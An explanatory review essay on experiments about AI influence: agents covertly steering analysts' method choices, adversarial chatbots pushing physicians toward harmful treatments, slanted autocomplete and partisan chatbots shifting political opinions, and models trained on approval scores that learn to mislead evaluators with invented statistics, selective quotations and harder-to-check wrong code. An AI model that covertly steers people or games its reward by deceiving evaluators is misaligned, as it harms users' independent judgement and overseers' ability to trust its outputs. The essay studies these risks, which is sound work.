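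### How much the agent decided

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, the first number or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it.

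The researchers acknowledge that many analysts probably had no opinion when the agent spoke, so it was often helping them form a view rather than changing one they already held. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might prefer the other option.

The agent also changed minds. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and only about 7% of the time when it agreed. Because the coin was equally likely to put the agent on either side, these analysts ended up with the agent's option roughly three-quarters of the time. The agent usually spoke first, so this result probably comes from fewer than 50 of the 200 decisions, but a gap of 53 percentage points is too large to put down to chance.

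The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time). The true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 35 points.

The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as discontinuing a service they had found to raise productivity by 6%. The side the agent took raised the rate of such recommendations by 23 percentage points, but this could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

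The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly. By that stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for the agent's opinion, but the agent had already influenced the choices behind the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four analytical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Some of that improvement may be luck, because four coins can land in 16 ways and there were at most 50 recommendations to predict. Still, it is what one would expect if the choices determined the estimate and the estimate determined the recommendation.

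Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. Researchers often register a plan before they collect data, so that they can't try several analyses and report the most striking one. The late registration hardly affects the main result. Even if all 17 followed the agent on every analytical decision, the other 33 analysts must have followed it on about 79% of theirs.

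A more serious limit is that everyone did the same task, with synthetic data. An analyst who had worked with a real cooperative for years might know which kind of productivity its board cared about, or could ask. The agent would then have fewer gaps to fill.

### What the analysts noticed

None of the analysts guessed that someone else had chosen the agent's position, and those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others. The lack of suspicion doesn't show that the analysts thought the agent was impartial. An analyst could have noticed that the agent favored yield per hectare without suspecting that anyone had assigned it that position.

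Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, even though they had often adopted its choices. Those ratings could be accurate, because the question was about the recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was weakest. An analyst could have drawn her own conclusion from the estimate without noticing how much the agent had shaped the estimate.

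The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. What their explanations mostly left out was the agent, even when they repeated its arguments.

The steering was covert because the analysts didn't know that the agent would have argued for the other option if the coin had landed differently. But they could read everything the agent told them, and its instructions required it to be honest, so the steering could work through their reasoning and didn't have to bypass it. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, goes too far in calling the result classic subliminal manipulation.

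Telling them about the coin might not have restored their independence. An essay in The Transmitter recounts a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, in which people played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Players who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance still rated both their own performance and the computer's competence higher than players who received generic feedback did. Praise differs from a statistical argument, and the players weren't experts, but the result suggests that people can respond to a computer's feedback even when they know it is meaningless.

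### Was it reasonable to follow the agent?

Following the agent was often sensible for an analyst considering one choice at a time. Both options were defensible, and someone new to farming might have no reason to prefer either. People routinely accept well-argued suggestions from competent colleagues, and checking every one would defeat the purpose of having help.

The agent also seems to have been good at the work. Of the 61 analysts the researchers recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. That is about 6 analyses out of 11 and 3 out of 50, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The analysts without AI took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it.

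Those 11 people chose to work without AI and may have differed from the other 50 in skill or effort, so the comparison can't show how many errors the agent prevented. It also concerns mistakes, whereas the coin flips settled choices in which neither option was a mistake. An agent may well make an analysis more accurate while leaving less of the judgement to the analyst.

The main argument against deferring to the agent is that the choices mattered to the board. An analyst could reasonably let the agent pick between yield per hectare and yield per dollar if the two gave similar answers. But if one gives 6% and the other 1%, it is more useful to report both and let the board decide what it meant by productivity. An analyst who never asked about the alternative might not have known there was a difference to report.

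The agent's preference was also less informative than it appeared. When a colleague recommends one measure, she has usually compared it with the other, so her recommendation is some evidence that it is better. In this trial, a coin flip decided which measure the agent favoured, so its preference was no evidence, whatever the merits of its arguments. The analysts couldn't have known that. In ordinary work, an agent's preferences come from something other than a coin flip, and whether to trust them depends on what that source is.

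### Preferences that nobody assigned

The researchers also ran the task with an agent that had no assigned side. It picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. The researchers had selected decisions in which both options were defensible, so a competent human analyst might have chosen differently on any of them. The agent's consistency is therefore not necessarily a sign of good judgement.

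This matters more when many people use the same agent. Suppose that 50 teams study similar programmes without AI, and half measure yield per hectare and half measure yield per dollar. Readers can see that the answer depends on the measure. If all 50 use one agent and mostly accept its preferred measure, the reports will agree, and readers may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues warned of this kind of false consensus and of the risk that safety reviews of AI would become less independent.

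Anthropic's economic research team has raised the same concern about whole fields. When it introduced a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, the team warned that AI's distinctive analytical choices could influence what people collectively understand about the economy and society.

An agent's preferences may also depend on what it believes about the subject. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents analysed identical numbers under different descriptions of what the numbers were about. The researchers had measured the agents' beliefs about each topic beforehand. In all three domains, the agents reached an affirmative conclusion most often when the description fitted their beliefs, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it went against their beliefs.

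Some of this is legitimate, because a person with good grounds for expecting an effect should need less new evidence to accept it. This is the "Bayesian" part of the title. But the researchers also found suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a preferred conclusion influences how the analysis is done, and the descriptions changed how some agents worked. If analysts adopt an agent's choices as readily as they did in the coin-flip trial, they may also be adopting its beliefs, which rarely appear in any record of the decision.

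Earlier research has shown that human analysts' beliefs also affect their choices. But different people lean in different directions, so comparing analyses from several people gives readers some protection against any one person's leanings, while comparing several from the same AI agent gives much less.

The gap in the analysts' explanations matters because readers normally take a signature on a recommendation to mean that a qualified person has made an independent judgement. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, warns that an analysis can look sound while depending heavily on choices that its author barely considered. A reviewer who checks the code and calculations will find nothing wrong. If she asks why the analyst measured yield per hectare, she will probably hear a good reason, but she won't learn that the agent supplied it or that there was an equally good reason to choose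 the alternative.

### Physicians and harmful advice

The analyst trial had no wrong option for an expert to reject. Expert knowledge should be more useful against plainly bad advice. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* reports a test of this with 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. They made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from this field, which they knew better than the analysts knew farming.

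Each physician used the model in both versions, the adversarial one that pushed harmful options and the aligned one that pushed correct ones. The researchers relied on expert consensus to establish which options were correct and which were harmful. The results cover 2,485 decision points, or about 11 per physician:

| | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
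| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Neither (the remainder) | 15% | 26% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adversarial model raised the rate of harmful decisions by 47 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The rate of correct decisions fell further, by 58 points, because some physicians who avoided the harmful option still failed to choose the correct one. Counting only harmful decisions therefore understates how much the bad advice worsened decisions.

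Because the comparison is with good advice, these figures don't show how many physicians would have chosen correctly without AI. On difficult cases, that share might be well below 83%.

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Some of the 141 might have made a harmful decision whatever the model advised, and 21 physicians did make one with the aligned model. Even if all 21 were among the 141, at least 120 physicians (53% of the total) made a harmful decision only with the adversarial model and reported nothing unusual.

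By the same kind of calculation, the hidden-aim adviser in Sabour and colleagues' purchase scenarios moved at least 20 in every 100 decisions without reported suspicion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 53% counts physicians who went wrong at least once over several decisions. The physicians' result leaves more room for unreported doubts. Even if about half of the 120 had private suspicions, more than a quarter of the physicians would still have gone wrong without any.

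In *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, Yesil (2026) points out that the cases were simulated and the steering was deliberate. The experiment can't show that the systems in hospitals steer physicians this way. A physician treating a real patient could also ask a colleague and would see whether the patient got worse.

### Experience and training

Some physicians seem to have resisted better than others. If the decision points were evenly split between the two conditions, each physician faced five or six where the model steered them toward a harmful choice. If all the physicians had been equally likely to give way each time, only about six of the 225 would have avoided a harmful decision altogether, but 35 did. This may be partly because decisions within a case were connected, so a physician who got the first one right was likely to get the next one right too. It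 would still be useful to know whether those 35 had anything in common.

Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience gave no clear protection against being steered. With 225 participants, the study is fairly good evidence that long experience isn't a strong defence. But it only compared specialists with each other, and a medical student or a physician from an unrelated field might have done worse than any of them.

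The evidence about the analysts is thinner. Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家, but a trial of 50 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. For example, if the more experienced half had followed the agent on 82% of decisions and the less experienced half on 90%, the gap could be mistaken for chance. Even with that gap, the experienced analysts would have followed advice determined by a coin flip on most decisions.

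Training in AI use did not fully protect physicians from errors in ChatGPT's suggestions in a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and the physicians in that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* appears to report the same trial, which ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

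That trial shows that trained physicians did worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong, even though they were free to ignore them. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also measured over-reliance on an AI that made mistakes, not steering by a model that used a conversation to move them toward a target.

### When a correct answer exists

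The closest available comparison with non-experts is the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. Their investors, like the physicians, received advice that favoured either the right answer or a wrong one. The analysts' agent also pushed in opposite directions, although neither direction was wrong. In all three cases it is possible to compare how often people chose an option when the AI promoted it with how often they chose it when the AI promoted something else:

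| Participants | Decision | Was there a correct answer? | Difference between opposite pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Choice between two funds | Yes, from the fees | 53 points |
| Physicians | Diagnosis and treatment | Yes, by expert consensus | 58 points |
| Analysts | Four choices of method | No | 72 points |

The physicians moved about as far as the investors did. If expertise gave strong protection, one might have expected them to move much less, particularly as the investors had only pennies at stake. But the physicians' neurocritical care decisions were much harder than comparing fees, which takes only arithmetic. Expertise may have helped them do as well as they did on decisions that a layperson could not have made competently. The two experiments also used different chatbots with different instructions, so the five-point gap between their results means little.

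The analysts were swayed the most, perhaps because their question had no correct answer. An analyst who prefers yield per hectare knows that yield per dollar is also defensible and loses little by switching, whereas a physician who knows that a treatment is dangerous has a reason to refuse it, however well the chatbot argues.

Whether there is a correct answer also determines what the harm is. The physicians made decisions that other experts judged harmful, so a hospital could detect the problem by comparing their choices with expert consensus, even if the physicians had noticed nothing. This kind of check would not work on the analysts, because nothing in their reports was wrong. To detect the agent's influence, Herdagdelen and colleagues had to assign its preferences at random and compare what different analysts chose. An organisation that uses one agent with one set of preferences cannot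 make that comparison.

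## Can an undisclosed slant change political opinions?

Shoppers and physicians may ask a chatbot for advice on a decision, but people seldom ask one for advice on their political opinions. If a model's slant affects those opinions at all, it will often do so while the person is doing something else, such as drafting a post or looking up an unfamiliar law. Such slants changed opinions in several short experiments, but they changed very little in an eight-week experiment where the topic had to come up naturally.

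### Writing assistants that take a side

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people whether social media is good for society. Participants answered in at least five sentences, as a reply to a post on a mock-up of Reddit. Some wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Whenever these participants paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested how the text might continue, and they could accept the suggestion word by word with the tab key.

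The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to explain either why social media was good or why it was bad. A single instruction at the start was not enough, because the model generated text that agreed with participants who argued firmly for the other side. The researchers therefore added another instruction just before the latest sentence.

In Waldron (2023), *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. The assistant had supplied some of the words, so the paragraphs alone are weak evidence of what people believed. But those with the slanted assistant were also significantly more likely to hold its opinion in a later survey. The researchers delayed the key survey question so that participants would feel less pressure to give the answer the researchers seemed to want.

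Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion", in which the assistant makes one opinion easier to write than another, much as a default setting makes one choice easier. The conditions of their experiment favoured finding an effect, because the slant was deliberately strong and few people have entrenched views on the topic.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) tested more contested questions in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was roughly half a point on a scale from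 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

Particle.news reports that people's opinions shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text. The shift therefore can't be explained only by people putting their names to the assistant's words. Reading the suggestions seems to have been enough to change their opinions.

Most participants were unaware of the bias. Unlike for the purchase decisions, we can't calculate the minimum number of people who were influenced without suspecting it, because the half-point shift in opinion is an average. It could come from a few people changing their opinions a lot or many changing them slightly.

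### Chatbots with a party line

A slanted model has more opportunity to influence people in conversation than through autocomplete. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and hidden text gave the liberal and conservative ones their slant. Participants knew only that they would be using AI.

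In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed each with the chatbot and then gave their opinions again. Conservatives usually support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), and liberals usually support the other, such as building multifamily housing. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% of first messages asked what the topic was.

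In five of the eight comparisons with the neutral chatbot, participants showed a statistically significant shift towards the slanted chatbot's side, including some from the opposite party. Democrats who discussed a conservative topic with the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in favour of the topic, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. The conservative chatbot reduced support for the liberal topics in both parties.

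The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on the liberal topics compared with the neutral chatbot, because the neutral one had also moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction. A model that declines to take sides when asked directly can still describe a topic in a way that favours one side, which makes it difficult to use as a neutral control.

In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between four services. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and revised it. Average changes in the share of the budget, in percentage points, were largest when the chatbot came from the other party:

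| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

These are changes from each person's first budget, so they include any revisions people would also have made after neutral feedback. Of the 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot, 12 were significant.

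Fisher and colleagues found no reliable difference in the persuasion techniques the three chatbots used. The chatbots differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a fairer society. As with the shopping advisers, checking the transcripts for manipulative tactics would have revealed little.

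Afterwards, the researchers asked participants directly whether the model was biased. Among those with a slanted chatbot, 54% answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", and the chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. This does not settle whether noticing a slant protects people from it, because many participants may have been guessing. Someone answering at random would also say yes about half the time, and the analysis left out the neutral group's answers, so nobody can tell how many of the 54% had detected anything. If many were guessing, their answers would not separate those who noticed from those who didn't, and the two groups would look alike even if noticing helped.

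### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic, made sure participants dealt with it and measured their opinions within the same session. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla removed those conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had the same chatbot without the slant. The third also had the chatbot without the slant, and then a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

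Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a very small shift compared with how widely people's attitudes differ. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, which puts the true effect between slightly negative and about 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range. Even an effect of 0.12 would mean that eight weeks of covert argument changed opinions a third as much as one open conversation.

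This is stronger evidence about everyday influence than the lack of visible effects in politics. A week before the paper appeared, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world. That argument is strongest for open campaigns. Covert steering could go unnoticed in the real world, but a randomised experiment would still detect its effects.

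### How far an open argument can go

The 21-point figure is large, but research on open persuasion has also found large effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

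| Persuader | Shift in agreement against control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

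Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. People can therefore miss false statements even when they can see which side the speaker is on.

AI can also change what people do. In another of the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The two studies included 14,779 people, and the conversations raised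 the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

In both projects, the model argued for one proposal or petition throughout the conversation, so participants could see its aim. Neither project compared open with hidden aims, so neither measures covert influence. The results show how persuasive a model can be when it argues openly and has someone's attention. Both teams paid their participants and warn that such attention may be hard to get elsewhere.

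### Why the covert effect was so small

To change someone's mind, an argument has to reach them and they have to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this distinction, which comes from the political scientist John Zaller, to chatbots. For the eight-week experiment, it gives a simple formula:

average effect = share of users who met the slant × average effect on those users.

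Everyone in the open-persuasion group was due to have a conversation about the policy. In the covert group, only those who raised it could meet the slant, and people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may never mention economic policy. Very different combinations give the same overall result:

| Share of users who met the slant | Effect on those users needed for 0.034 overall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 |
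| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

In the top row, covert argument works nearly as well as an open conversation, but the chatbot seldom has an opportunity to use it. In the bottom row, the chatbot can use it with every user, but it hardly works. The abstract's conclusion, that survey experiments probably overstate the risk because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations, fits the top row best. That conclusion would reassure a government worried about mass opinion, but not a user about to ask the chatbot about that policy.

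A hidden persuader may also have to argue less forcefully. The chatbot had to answer whatever the user asked, and a long one-sided speech might have revealed its slant. Making fewer claims probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cut the number of claims the AI made by two-thirds, its persuasive effect fell by only about 30%. But a model slipping an argument into an answer about something else might have room for only one or two claims.

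Other experiments have produced different results on how much a model can change opinions without openly arguing a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when instructed to argue a side but had no detectable effect when they simply provided information. The chatbots in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues also mostly answered requests for information, but they had hidden instructions to lean one way, and they did change opinions.

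A hidden slant avoids the resistance people show when they are told that a model is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who saw the message pushed back more. The open conversation therefore probably did better despite its openness, because it had the user's full attention and could make the whole case.

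Some of the effect may have faded before the final measurement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. If the effect keeps fading at that rate, a conversation at a random point in the eight weeks would retain about half its effect at the end. That could explain a twofold gap but not a tenfold one, and returning to the topic would have renewed the effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a greater loss when they contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, with the AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9.

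Prior commitment may help explain why the eight-week effect was smaller than those in the short experiments. The covert chatbot always argued against a view the user already held, whereas Fisher and colleagues had chosen topics that most people knew little about. Prior commitment can't by itself explain the gap between covert and open persuasion, because random assignment gave both groups the same mix of firm and weak opinions. Firm opinions might still resist a passing remark better than a sustained argument. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, so opposition is not a great barrier to a sustained argument.

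The comparison between the groups can't separate the other three explanations, because the covert and open conditions differed in how many people discussed the policy, how strongly the chatbot could argue and how long before the final survey it argued. Researchers could settle the first point by using the chat logs to identify the users who raised the policy, then comparing their attitudes with those of people who raised it with the unmodified chatbot. If the covert effect among those users were close to 0.36, the main limit would be how few people discussed the policy. If it were close to zero, either the covert argument was weak or its effect faded quickly.

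### When the user brings the question

The eight-week experiment left to chance whether participants encountered the slant. Someone who asks a slanted chatbot which fund to choose will encounter it in the answer. Every investor who consulted the chatbot in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues did so, and the effect was large. The small political effect therefore gives little reason to expect slanted advice to have a small effect.

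The other explanations also apply less when someone is asking for advice. A model can recommend an option without revealing a slant, because the user wanted a recommendation. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, compared with about 6% when they were learning about an unfamiliar topic. It matters less that the persuasive effect fades, since a person who acts on advice straight away has already bought the product or signed the form by then. And people often ask for advice because they haven't made up their minds.

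However, guaranteed contact with an AI isn't always enough to change behavior. In the donation experiment by Cheung and colleagues, the AI without a hidden aim didn't detectably change what people gave.

Political questions can also take this form, for instance when a voter asks a chatbot to compare two candidates the night before an election. The budget task comes closest to testing this, but its participants were playing a mayor and had no real money or votes to lose. A voter with strong party loyalty might be much harder to persuade than an undecided one, who might be easier to persuade than the participants were. The effect would need to last only until the next day.

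Attitudes may be the wrong thing to measure in such cases. In the petition studies, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A covert adviser might affect whether a voter turns out without changing her opinions, and the eight-week figures on attitudes would not show that effect.

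## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

In the experiments on advice and political opinions, researchers gave the model a side to favour, but Wen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to mislead people without any such instruction. They trained small models to maximise automatic stand-ins for human approval. After the training, evaluators accepted many more of the models' wrong answers, although the models had become no more accurate. A later re-examination found faults in the training that probably enlarged the effect and may have created much of it. The experiment is still good evidence that models can learn to mislead people in this way, but it is not a reliable guide to how often they do.

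### From a higher score to a mistaken judgement

The hypothesis uses the three standards introduced earlier: true correctness (*R\**), the judgement of people with limited time (*R*<sup>human</sup>), and the automatic score that training maximises (*R*<sup>train</sup>).

Training can raise the reward a model is trained on (*R*<sup>train</sup>) without raising the reward its developers actually care about (*R\**). Researchers have seen this many times, usually in forms that were obvious to anyone who looked. Wen and colleagues mention a boat in a computer game that circled to hit the same target over and over, and a summarising model whose barely readable summaries scored highly on an automatic measure.

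Misleading people is harder than exploiting the training score, *R*<sup>train</sup>, because the model gets no feedback during training from the people who will judge it later. Tricks that exploit weaknesses in the score will also work on these people, and raise their ratings (*R*<sup>human</sup>), only if the people share those weaknesses. They may well share them when the score was built to imitate human ratings.

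Approval depends on three quantities:

approval = correctness × share of correct outputs accepted + (1 − correctness) × false positive rate.

A developer would welcome higher approval if it came from better accuracy or from evaluators recognising more of the correct outputs. In unintended sophistry, approval rises because evaluators mistake a larger share of incorrect outputs for correct ones, which increases the false positive rate.

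### Reading questions and programming problems

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (some 3,700 words). The researchers kept only the correct answer to each question and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it.

They first trained Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate human answers and arguments. They then trained it further with one of two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two models and vote for the better reply.

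The programming task used the model DeepSeek-Coder-7B and APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test for its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

There were too few human ratings of such programs to train a reward model, so the programming experiment imitated RLHF with a fixed rule based on how people judged programs in a pilot study. Evaluators in the pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This score correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts less closely, at 0.49.

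The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could refer to the passage but had only three minutes per question, while reading a whole passage at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes. The programming evaluators were 10 computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

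These evaluators were probably better than average. The researchers hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who blindly agreed with the model or worked carelessly. They paid the rest more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after training.

### More approval for the same accuracy

In all three comparisons, approval and the false positive rate rose:

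| Task and training score | Approval (points) | Share of verdicts that were mistaken | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

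The figures also make it possible to work out where the extra approvals went. Each approval goes to either a correct or a wrong output, and each mistaken verdict either accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one. It follows that, per 100 outputs,

change in wrong outputs accepted = (change in approval + change in mistaken verdicts − change in correctness) ÷ 2.

On the reading task with the general reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2 = 9.3 points. Total approvals rose by 9.4 points, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong answers.

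The figures for the other two comparisons assume that correctness did not change. The programming result is then much the same, with evaluators accepting about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and the same number of correct ones. With the task-specific reward model, they accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer correct ones. A 2-point change in correctness would change each of these numbers by only 1.

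Each false positive rate is based on only about 100 questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With one verdict per output, the margin of error on each increase is about 13 points. The increases were 18 to 24 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the comparison, made more mistakes after the model's training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes either way, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

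Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, but this finding is weaker. In the programming task, a correct verdict given with complete confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1, while "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who was only guessing could have averaged $5 by always claiming complete confidence. For this reason, Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

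To see whether the flawed scores were responsible, the researchers also trained models on true correctness and had evaluators judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less. This rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning makes any model more misleading. On the reading task, however, this training rewarded only the choice of answer, not the argument. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. The control therefore mainly confirms that arguments become more persuasive when training rewards persuasive arguments.

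### How the wrong answers convinced people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. When asked what would happen if money moved to open-access journals, which are free to read, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which persuaded the evaluator. The starting model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical.

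The trained model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. An evaluator who checked such a quotation would find it in the text, and would have to read more of the passage to discover that it didn't settle the question. The trained model was also more likely than the starting model to defend one answer throughout and to make subtler errors about cause and effect. In one case, the starting model switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made the flaw in its argument easier to notice.

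In the examples that Wen and colleagues examined, wrong programs from the trained model passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, typically three to five, while those from the starting model typically failed the first test. This could have happened without the model learning anything about people, because its training rewarded programs that handled simple cases and evaluators tested simple cases.

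The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The evaluator easily found the fault in the starting model's program, which was clearer, but approved the trained model's program.

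Some of the change in the programs was an improvement. Evaluators often began by looking for places where unusual input would crash the program, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. If training removes the errors that people notice, the remaining errors will be harder to notice on average. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious errors, of which evaluators accept 2, and 20 subtle ones, of which they accept 12. The false positive rate is 14 in 40, or 35%. If training removes all the obvious errors, the rate rises to 12 in 20, or 60%, even though evaluators accept two fewer errors.

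*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that, when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A better model can therefore have a higher false positive rate. This harmless explanation does not fit Wen and colleagues' results, because correctness did not improve and they compared the same questions before and after training. However, a program can become less obviously broken without becoming correct, so part of the increase in the false positive rate on programming tasks may reflect partial improvements.

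### Missing passages

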